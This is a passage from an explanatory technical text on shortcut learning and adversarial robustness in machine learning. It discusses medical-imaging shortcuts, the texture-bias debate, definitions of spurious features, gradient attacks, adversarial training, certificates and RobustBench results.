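$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{s+\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

With centres of length 1 and $s = 0.5$, the final weight is about 0.49 for a large cluster and 0.05 for a small one. Both weights would be 1 if there were no variance within the clusters, so the lasting imbalance depends on that variance. A longer centre always raises the eigenvalue, which speeds up learning, but beyond a certain length it lowers the final weight, so a cluster that is learned faster can have less lasting influence.

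An earlier explanation was that models learn shortcuts because the usual loss pushes examples as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. Lim and colleagues show that shortcuts can persist even with a strong penalty on large outputs, which counteracts this effect, so this push cannot be the only cause.

They also tested a larger network, ResNet-18, on photograph datasets including Waterbirds. As in the example above, 95% of the training backgrounds in Waterbirds match the bird, but only half of the test backgrounds do. Labels based on the shortcut aligned better with the top eigenfunctions than the true labels did. However, the researchers chose the shortcut labels by hand after inspecting the network's predictions, which weakens this evidence. In a more controlled test on images of digits, they enlarged a corner patch that predicted the label, and the alignment increased with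 the size of the patch.

The balance between features can also change during training. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on coloured digits where colour was the shortcut. The networks learned the colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images, which carried no information about the label, strengthened the reliance on colour. Using smaller batches (fewer examples per training step) weakened that reliance. Their theory predicts that training on all the data at once favours the shortcut and training on small batches favours the intended feature, but it assumes that separate parts of the network already handle the two features.

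### Pneumonia, COVID-19 and sentence pairs

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random X-ray without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

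Pneumonia was much more common in Mount Sinai's data (34.2% of images) than in the NIH's (1.2%) or Indiana's (1.0%). A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone, 0.733 on the NIH's alone, and 0.815 on Indiana's. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861 on the combined test, because most images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and most images without it came from the NIH. Within a single hospital, that rule gives every patient the same score, so its AUC is 0.5.

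These results suggest that the model used the hospital as a clue, but the hospitals differed in many other ways. Zech and colleagues therefore assembled five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The datasets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
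|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the models did on the i.i.d. test. But all four models trained on unequal rates did worse in Indiana than the model trained on equal rates. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, because the researchers set the correlation between hospital and disease themselves. The Indiana figures are imprecise, though, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

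Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Heat maps showed that this network responded to the metal tokens that technicians place on patients, which appear in the corner of the image. The heat maps came from the hospital network, although later accounts, including those by Geirhos and colleagues and by Bell and Wang (2026) in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, describe the pneumonia model as detecting the tokens. Covering the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 73% of the regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% certainty.

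A model can learn a shortcut even when all its training data comes from one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell without error whether a portable X-ray was taken on a ward or in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use signs of where an X-ray was taken to help predict pneumonia.

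DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found shortcuts in models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Developers had often taken images of infected patients from one collection and images of uninfected patients from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. The models were accurate on held-out images from the same collections but failed on images from new hospitals. Methods that trace a prediction back to parts of the image showed that the models relied on features unrelated to the disease, such as markings near the edge of the X-ray.

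A drop in performance alone does not show that a model has learned a shortcut. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* reports that another model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a larger and more recent set of X-rays, and discusses changes in vaccination, disease severity and patient age as possible reasons. Such changes could lower the AUC of even a model that relies only on the lungs.

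McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested language models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models used a shortcut, answering "yes" whenever the first sentence contained all the words of the second. That rule often works on ordinary test questions, but it fails on a pair such as "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". Their test, HANS, contains many pairs on which this rule or one of two narrower versions of it gives the wrong answer. Models trained on a standard dataset did very poorly on HANS, including BERT, which was then among the best.

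Because the researchers specified the rule beforehand, they could predict which questions a model would get wrong and what it would answer. Errors that fit such a prediction are better evidence of a shortcut than low accuracy on a hard test. Average accuracy over all the pairs could hide the pattern, since a model that always answers "yes" is right on every pair where the second sentence follows from the first. Geirhos and colleagues describe a related finding from a test of argument comprehension, where BERT scored above chance partly by using the word "not" as a cue. Its accuracy fell to chance once researchers removed such cues from the data.

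### Does image recognition rely on texture?

Researchers still disagree about one of the best-known supposed shortcuts, the reliance of convolutional networks (CNNs) on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and CNNs assigned each image to one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1% of the time, and three other CNNs between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time.

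The training data appeared to be part of the cause. When the team retrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures whose textures they had replaced with the styles of random paintings, its share of shape answers rose to 81%. They also tested a network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and so could not relate distant parts of an object. Its five best guesses included the right label for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10% of the restyled pictures when it was trained and tested on those. A model can therefore score well on ImageNet without using an object's overall shape.

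Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the mixed images were an unfair test. The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave networks more evidence for the texture. The textures also contained colours and pieces of outline. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the categories, which may have drawn their attention to shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the objection about backgrounds. In its experiments, removing the texture outside the object substantially raised shape scores across a set of 86 networks.

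Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture with a filter that keeps edges, and disrupted shape by cutting images into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid mainly breaks up the overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

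| | Texture smoothed | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 97 | 76 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80 | 83 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 94 | 62 |
| CLIP | 95 | 96 | 76 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the basic network relies mainly on local shape. But the 80% and the 28% are hard to compare, because there is no common unit for how much texture a filter removes and how much shape a shuffle destroys. Comparing the network with people is safer, and the basic ResNet-50 loses more accuracy than people do whichever kind of information is missing, including texture. Burgert and colleagues also acknowledge that shuffling creates artificial edges between the pieces, which may confuse a network for reasons other than the loss of shape.

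Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both methods for depending on ratios. A model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When networks could choose among all of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, they named the right shape on only 4% of the mixed images and the right texture on 21%, so the original scores came from images that the networks mostly failed to recognise. Kim and colleagues made separate sets of images that show either shape or texture alone. On these, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, almost neutral, compared with 0.77 on the mixed images. But this score shows how well a network can use each cue when the other is absent, and a network that can use both might still follow texture when they conflict.

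These studies undermine the claim that convolutional networks have a strong and general texture bias. The results for modern training also show that architecture alone does not determine how much a network relies on local detail. The finding that older networks depended more than people on small-scale structure has held up better than the claim of a general texture bias.

Burgert and colleagues also found that models for satellite images depended more on texture than models for ordinary photographs, and that models for medical images depended more on colour. Fields and residential areas look like textures from above, and colour can help diagnose a skin disease. A feature that is a shortcut for recognising cats may be the right one to use in another task.

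### Who decides which rule is intended?

Researchers often call a shortcut feature "spurious". In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found that only 12 used a causal definition. Researchers more often objected to a correlation because it would not hold in new data (126 papers), because it was irrelevant to the task (104), because it could cause harm (80) or because a person would not use it (53). Some papers included several of these reasons.

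The reasons can lead to different conclusions. For example, an app might identify birds in ordinary photographs. A blurred white bird far out at sea is more likely to be a gull than a dove, and an experienced birdwatcher would take the sea into account. The background is legitimate evidence for this app, although it is the shortcut feature in the Waterbirds dataset.

A causal definition could rule out the background, since pasting a dove onto a picture of the sea doesn't turn the dove into a gull. But if features must cause the label, the definition would also rule out the shadow that pneumonia leaves on an X-ray, because the disease causes the shadow. If a feature may instead be an effect of the label, the definition allows the sea, because a bird's species influences where it lives. It also allows some features that doctors would reject. Zech and colleagues discuss pneumothorax, a collapsed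 lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. The tube is an effect of the disease, and a model can get many X-rays right by detecting it. Such a model might miss new patients in an emergency department, who have no tube yet.

Appealing to relevance is less precise, because papers seldom explain what makes a feature relevant. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of an angler holding up a tench, a kind of fish. The angler is irrelevant only because the dataset gives each image a single label, and this image's label is "tench".

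Requiring a correlation to be stable across settings works better for the bird app. It allows the app to use the link between gulls and the sea, which holds in most places where people photograph birds. The link would fail on edited pictures or in an aquarium, but Bell and Wang point out that every correlation fails under some distribution. Anyone who claims that a correlation is stable therefore has to specify the settings in which it should hold. Stability is also not enough. Doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes, and Zech and colleagues warn that a model relying on such a cue might generalise well and still be of little clinical use. Defining shortcuts by their failure on out-of-distribution tests could also miss this case, because a model that detects chest tubes might pass at any hospital whose patients have already received treatment.

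If the standard is likeness to human judgement, the app could use the background, but only to a degree. Geirhos and colleagues report that people recognise objects faster in a familiar setting, but that missing context affects people much less than it affects networks. People also differ from one another, and much of the research on human vision has studied people in rich Western countries. For some tasks, human judgement is the wrong standard. Many medical systems, for example, are meant to detect what doctors miss.

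A correlation can be real and stable but still worth rejecting because relying on it causes harm. Online comments that mention minority groups are more often abusive, because those groups receive a lot of abuse. A filter that uses this correlation will block harmless comments in which people mention their own identity. This criterion gives little guidance for the bird app, since relying on the sea harms nobody.

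Li and colleagues try to define the terms mathematically. They call a feature "core" if it divides the examples into exactly the same groups as the correct labels do. To decide whether the background is a shortcut relative to the bird, they examine two kinds of pairs of photographs. In one kind the backgrounds differ and the birds are of the same type, and in the other the backgrounds match and the birds differ. For each kind they calculate how often the model gives both photographs the same answer, minus how often the correct labels are the same. Call the results $S_{\text{back}}$ and $S_{\text{bird}}$. The shortcut bias is

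$$\frac{S_{\text{bird}}-S_{\text{back}}}{2}$$

A model that uses only the background has $S_{\text{back}} = 0-1 = -1$ and $S_{\text{bird}} = 1-0 = 1$, so its bias is 1. If a model always identifies the bird correctly, both terms and the bias are 0.

This definition is useful for comparing two named features, but designers still have to say which features they want the model to use, in which settings and for what purpose. A feature is core only in relation to a chosen set of examples. If that set contained no mismatched photographs, the background would count as core too. The definition also fits poorly where no feature determines the label perfectly, as when diagnosing pneumonia from an X-ray alone. Li and colleagues prove that if a core feature exists, any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has some shortcut relative to it. The model's own output can usually serve as that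 shortcut, so the theorem applies even to a model whose only fault is misclassifying blurred birds.

That decision is hardest for features that people cannot recognise. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) suggested that some of the features networks use may be real patterns that humans cannot perceive, while others may be artefacts of how networks process data. Tiny changes to an image can reverse some of these features, which connects them with adversarial examples. Accepting only the features that humans use would rule out all of them, including any that could improve a diagnosis. It would be fairer to test whether they still predict the label in data from other instruments and places, although a feature could pass that test and still be as unhelpful for diagnosis as a chest tube. In most parts of Zech and colleagues' X-rays, a casual viewer could not see the traces that hospitals had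 left. Those traces were highly predictive on the combined test but did not help to diagnose patients in Indiana.

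## Adversarial robustness: when someone searches for the error

Expected error does not show how often an attacker can make a model fail, so researchers use a second measure, robust error.

### Robust error and threat models

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write robust error as the expected error $R_P(f)$ with a maximum added inside the average:

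$$R_P^{\Delta}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

The distribution $P$, the loss $\ell$ and the correct label $y$ are the same as in expected error, but the model receives $x+\delta$ instead of $x$. The alteration $\delta$ comes from a permitted set $\Delta$, and the maximum selects the alteration with the highest loss. Under the 0-or-1 loss, an input counts as an error if at least one permitted alteration makes the model wrong. Robust accuracy is 1 minus robust error, and it cannot exceed ordinary accuracy if $\Delta$ includes $\delta=0$, which leaves the input unchanged.

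Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker can choose a different alteration for every input. If it were outside, the attacker would have to use the same alteration for every input. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) deals with this more limited kind of attack.

A threat model specifies the set $\Delta$ and what the attacker knows. For images, $\Delta$ usually contains every alteration up to some size, which can be measured in several ways. An $L_\infty$ limit applies to each pixel value separately, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. An $L_2$ limit applies to the whole alteration, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

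These limits permit different attacks. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image, each scaled from 0 to 1. An $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 allows every value to change by 8/255, which gives an alteration with an $L_2$ length of $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$. A common $L_2$ limit of 0.5 forbids this alteration but allows a change of 0.5 to a single value, which the $L_\infty$ limit forbids. Robust accuracy under one limit therefore does not determine robust accuracy under the other.

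Robust accuracy also depends on the size of the limit. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports robust accuracy of 46.95% with a limit of 8/255 and 11.48% with a limit of 32/255, for one training method and one type of network on CIFAR-10.

An attacker has full access to the model in a white-box attack but not in a black-box attack. Mądry and colleagues used the same search method to attack one CIFAR-10 network under both conditions. The network classified 50.0% of the images correctly when they ran the search on the network itself, and 64.2% when they ran it on an independently trained copy and transferred the altered images. When the copy had trained only on ordinary images, the network classified 86.0% correctly. Calling a model "50% robust" or "86% robust" is therefore meaningless without specifying the threat model.

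### An optimal rule that an attacker can defeat

Suppose 10,000 sensors monitor a machine, and a model has to classify the machine as faulty ($y = +1$) or sound ($y = -1$). The two states are equally common. Each reading equals $0.05\,y$ plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the sign of a single reading is correct only 52% of the time. The model adds all the readings and classifies the machine as faulty if the sum is positive.

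The sum averages $10{,}000 \times 0.05\,y = 500\,y$, but its standard deviation is only $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$, because independent noise partly cancels. The model errs only when the noise exceeds five standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens about three times in ten million.

An attacker who shifts every reading by 0.1 against the label moves the sum by 1,000, so the average sum for a faulty machine falls from 500 to −500. Each shift is only a tenth of the noise in the reading. If the attacker chose the direction of each shift at random, the shifts would mostly cancel and typically move the sum by about 10.

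| Change to the readings | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99997% |
| 0.1 up or down at random | 99.99997% |
| 0.02 against the label | 99.87% |
| 0.05 against the label | 50% |
| 0.1 against the label | 0.00003% |
| 0.1 downwards, whatever the label | 50% |

In the last row, where the same alteration must be used for every input, the model misses nearly every faulty machine but is no less accurate on sound ones.

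No rule is more accurate on these data than the sum. Every sensor measures something that the designers want the model to use, so the model has not learned a shortcut. Better training would not make it robust to larger shifts. If the attacker shifts every reading by 0.05 against the label, readings from faulty and sound machines have the same distribution, and no rule can be right more than half the time.

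Tsipras and colleagues analysed a similar problem with an added feature that equals the label 95% of the time and is too large for the attacker to reverse. A rule that uses only this strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. A rule that uses the sum of the weak features is more than 99% accurate without the attack and less than 1% accurate under it. They proved that any rule with ordinary error $e$ has robust accuracy of at most $19e$ if the attacker may shift each feature by at least twice its average, which is 0.1 in the sensor example. A rule that is 99% accurate on ordinary data is therefore at most 19% accurate under such an attack.

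The proof relies on an attacker who can make the weak features indicate the wrong class while the strong feature is still right. The altered input then looks exactly like an ordinary input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Ordinary inputs with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data, and a very accurate rule must follow the weak features on nearly all of them. It therefore follows the weak features on the attacked inputs too, where they indicate the wrong class. The factor of 19 is 95% divided by 5%. Since the bound applies to every possible rule, more training data would not remove the conflict.

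Whether the sum rule counts as robust also depends on the threat model. *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (Richardson and Weiss, 2020) examines the Bayes-optimal classifier, the most accurate rule possible, for various distributions. One theorem covers two classes with the same amount of normally distributed noise in every direction. If the class centres are far apart relative to the noise, the optimal rule withstands changes of up to half the $L_2$ distance between them for almost all inputs.

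The centres in the sensor example are $0.1\sqrt{10{,}000} = 10$ apart. The most damaging alteration of length 2 still leaves accuracy at 99.87%, and reducing it to 50% takes a length of 5. The shift of 0.1 in every reading has a length of 10. An engineer would therefore call the rule robust under an $L_2$ limit of 2 but find that it fails almost every time under an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.1.

For other distributions, even a very small change to an input makes the optimal rule misclassify it. Richardson and Weiss show that this happens when one class hardly varies in some direction while the other varies widely. A tiny shift in that direction moves an input from the first class outside its class's narrow range but keeps it well within the range of the other.

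A model can also be vulnerable when the optimal rule is not. Richardson and Weiss generated artificial images of faces and digits from known probability distributions, so they could compute the optimal rule. In all 15 tasks where this rule was robust, a convolutional network learned an accurate but vulnerable rule. In smile recognition, for instance, fooling the optimal rule took alterations with an average $L_2$ length of 3.14, compared with 0.86 for the network. Training the network on up to a million images did not make it significantly more robust. A support vector machine with a suitable setting learned fairly robust rules from the same data.

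*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) describes a simple case in which two optimal rules differ in robustness. Some features are always zero in the data, so the weights that a linear rule gives them have no effect on its accuracy, and gradient descent never changes those weights from their starting values. An attacker can exploit these weights by making the features slightly different from zero. Setting the weights to zero would remove this weakness without changing the rule's answers on ordinary data.

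### Searching with gradients

In the sensor example, the best attack is obvious from the weights, but attacking a neural network usually requires a search. Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label for an image and looked for the smallest change that made the network give that label. They used an optimisation method that follows the gradient, which is how much the loss changes as each pixel changes. The search succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied.

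On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Some of the adversarial examples Szegedy and colleagues made for one network also fooled others. Of those made for one small network, 6.6% fooled another with larger layers, while somewhat stronger random noise fooled it on none of the images.

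Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a much faster attack, the fast gradient sign method. It changes every pixel by the full permitted amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x),y)\big)$$

The loss here is the smooth one used in training. For a linear rule, this single step is the most damaging change possible within an $L_\infty$ limit. If the rule has $n$ weights of average size $m$, its output moves by $\varepsilon m n$, which in the sensor example is $0.1 \times 1 \times 10{,}000 = 1{,}000$. Tiny changes to many features thus add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, although Richardson and Weiss dispute this. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, the method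 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

One step may not be enough when the gradient changes direction along the way. Mądry and colleagues therefore used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x^t),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result back inside the permitted limit whenever a step leaves it. The search can get stuck at an alteration that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so an attacker may restart it from several random points. When Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 starting points for each of several images, the final losses for each image were very similar. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks would seldom find an alteration with a much higher loss than PGD does, though a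 few isolated ones could still exist.

### Adversarial training

If attackers look for the alteration with the highest loss, a defender can train the model to keep that loss low. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner problem by choosing $\delta$, and the defender solves the outer one by choosing the model's parameters $\theta$. In adversarial training, the defender runs an attack such as PGD on each batch of training images, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. The defender has to repeat the attack at every step because each adjustment changes which alterations are harmful.

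Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure. Under certain conditions, the gradient of the loss at the worst alteration is also the gradient of the worst-case loss, so the adjustment goes in a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet these conditions, and PGD only approximates the worst alteration, but the worst-case loss fell steadily in the experiments.

For a linear rule, a defender can solve the inner problem exactly. The attack reduces the margin $y\,w^\top x$ by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose that $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in the problem with one strong feature and many weak ones. Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.05 to the average margin, but the attack subtracts 0.1, for a net loss of 0.05. A unit of weight on the strong feature adds 0.9, and the attack again subtracts only 0.1. Adversarial training therefore discards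 the weak features, and Tsipras and colleagues prove that the resulting rule is 95% accurate both with and without the attack.

Adversarial training partly works in neural networks. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training against perturbations of up to 8/255, its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under the strongest attack they tried. An ordinary network of a similar type in an early RobustBench table scored 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.00% under attack.

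A network's robustness depends on which attack the defender uses in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on a mixture of ordinary digits and digits altered with their one-step method, and its error under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adding random noise of the same size during training left the error between 86% and 91%. But Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against the one-step method with a large limit on the size of the alterations had no resistance to PGD, because they had adapted to the narrow set of alterations that a single step produces.

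The size of the network also affects whether adversarial training works. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave the same answer for every image, even though the same networks became accurate classifiers with ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues explain that separating whole neighbourhoods of images takes a more complicated decision boundary than separating the images alone.

### Failed attacks and certificates

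A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable at that input, but when an attack fails, a better one may still succeed. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* describes an attack as a search for a lower bound on robust error, so the accuracy that remains after it is an upper bound on robust accuracy. The network of Mądry and colleagues classified 56.1% of images correctly under the one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% with 20 steps. All three figures are upper bounds, and the lowest is the most informative.

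The gap between the bound and the truth can be very large. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven of them deprived the attacker of useful gradients, often unintentionally. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the limits the defenders had set for attackers.

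Some defences first clean up the image with a step that has no usable gradient. This blocks a simple gradient search, but alterations that fool the model still exist. Because the cleaned image closely resembles the original, Athalye and colleagues ran the step as usual and then calculated the gradient as if the step had changed nothing. This approximate gradient was good enough to find adversarial examples.

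They also list signs that an attack has failed for the wrong reason. One is that a single-step search does better than a search with many steps. Another is that random guessing finds errors that a gradient search misses. A third is that an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the alteration, when it should always succeed because the attacker can replace the image altogether.

A certificate is a proof that no permitted alteration of a given input changes the model's answer. In the sensor example, shifts of at most 0.02 per reading can move the sum by at most 200, so a sum of 350 must stay positive and nobody needs to try any attacks. The share of test inputs for which the model is right and has a certificate is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and the best known attack gives an upper bound. For the sensor rule, the two bounds meet at 99.87%, but for neural networks there is often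 a gap, because an input can be safe even when no one has proved it. A certificate covers only its stated threat model, so it guarantees nothing against larger or different kinds of alterations.

### Current results on RobustBench

RobustBench tests published models with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, so that researchers can no longer evaluate their own defences with weak attacks. In late 2020, its best CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 65.87% with perturbations limited to 8/255 per pixel. Mądry and colleagues' model scored 44.04%, slightly less than they had measured, and four other published defences scored less than 2%.

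Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, summarises the 186 adversarially trained models that RobustBench now lists.

| Images and limit | Models | Average ordinary accuracy | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

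The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the $L_\infty$ limit, by Amini and colleagues, classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Known attacks can turn a right answer into a wrong one for about 18% of the test images, even though the limit is small and researchers have worked on this benchmark for years. The 75.28% is an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might find errors that AutoAttack missed.

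Sources differ about which model leads. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a model by Bartoldson and colleagues as first on CIFAR-10. The paper's tests omit one of the four attacks and use only a quarter of the test images, and its scores are about half a point higher than RobustBench's. Small differences between leading models can therefore depend on the details of the test.

### When the correct answer changes

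Robust error assumes that a permitted alteration never changes the correct label. If an alteration does change the label, a model that keeps its original answer is wrong, but robust error counts that answer as right. Researchers call the altered input an invariance-based adversarial example, because the model's answer stays the same when it should change.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, produced extreme cases with no limit on the size of the alteration. They built a network that can run backwards, from its final values to the image. Only some of these values determine the label. They took the values that determine the label from one image and combined them with the remaining values from another. The resulting pictures looked like the second image but received exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet labels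 as the first. They used a gradient search to get much the same result with an ordinary network.

The same failure occurs within the distance limits that defenders use. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered MNIST digits so that people would read them as different digits, and asked 40 people to label them. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand, changing no pixel by more than 0.4. For 88% of these 50, at least 70% of the participants agreed on a new label.

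Tramèr and colleagues then tested a model with a certified robust accuracy of 87% for the same limit. On 100 digits altered by a program, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the participants only 63% of the time. On the digits edited by hand, it agreed with them only 12% of the time. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed answers that people considered wrong.

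Models that were more robust in the usual sense did worse on this test. With a limit of 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label for 33% of the digits that people had relabelled, while an adversarially trained network gave it for none. This comparison involves few images, because the program changed people's labels for only about a fifth of its 100 digits. However, Tramèr and colleagues found the same trend when they trained networks against increasingly large alterations.

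An ordinary test does not reveal the problem because such ambiguous digits hardly ever appear in MNIST. The data also contain features that are hard for an attacker to change but do not define the digit. Tramèr and colleagues mention the number of bright pixels, which helps predict the digit 8 in MNIST even after an attacker changes each pixel by up to 0.4. A model that relies on this number could have high robust accuracy and still be using a shortcut.

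Choosing a smaller limit does not fully solve the problem, because distance is a poor measure of whether an alteration changes what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph in which an alteration with an $L_2$ length of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A limit below 19 allows the model's output to change in response to meaningless alterations of that size, and a higher limit requires the model to label the pineapple a goldfinch.

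An ideal distance would place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Anyone with such a distance could classify new images perfectly by comparing them with one labelled example from each class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding the distance is therefore as hard as solving the original task.

How much this objection affects current benchmarks depends on the size of the changes they allow. The strongest evidence comes from MNIST, with changes of 0.3 or 0.4 per pixel. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255, about three times RobustBench's limit of 8/255, reliably misled people. The objection therefore applies less to RobustBench scores than to results for large limits, but a low limit also excludes many changes that people would easily ignore.

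The correct label of an altered input also depends on the task. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* shows that an optimal rule has no adversarial examples if the data cover all possible inputs and a fixed function assigns the correct label to every input, including altered ones. In the sensor example, the rule is optimal and any set of readings can occur, but there is no such function, because the label describes the machine and tampering with the readings does not repair it. If the task were instead to say which kind of machine a set of readings most resembles, shifting every reading by 0.1 would usually change the correct answer, and the model should then change its answer too.

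## Telling the three failures apart

A wrong answer looks the same whether the data changed, the model relied on a shortcut or someone tampered with the input. Finding the cause requires comparisons that vary only one of these factors. These comparisons are possible because each failure can occur without the other two.

### Each failure on its own

In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the blood pressure threshold for diagnosing hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80 mmHg, as Al Kibria (2019) explains in *Racial/ethnic disparities in prevalence, treatment, and control of hypertension among US adults*. In *Potential impacts of the 2017 American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association high blood pressure guideline*, Paul Muntner and colleagues applied both definitions to the same representative sample of US adults and found that 31.9% had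 hypertension under the old definition and 45.6% under the new one.

Suppose a model had learned the old definition perfectly. Everyone who met the old threshold also meets the new one, so the model is now wrong only about the 13.7% of adults who meet just the new one. Its accuracy drops from 100% to 86.3%, although nobody's blood pressure has changed. Concept shift is the only cause, because the model relies on blood pressure, as its designers intended, and nobody has altered its inputs.

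*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) suggests an example of a shortcut without a shift, a set of bird photographs in which every waterbird picture carries the photographer's signature and no landbird picture does. A model that relies only on the signature makes no mistakes as long as new photographs come from the same source. It may not be vulnerable to attack either. If the signature is large and dark, an attacker who can change each pixel only slightly cannot remove it or add a convincing copy.

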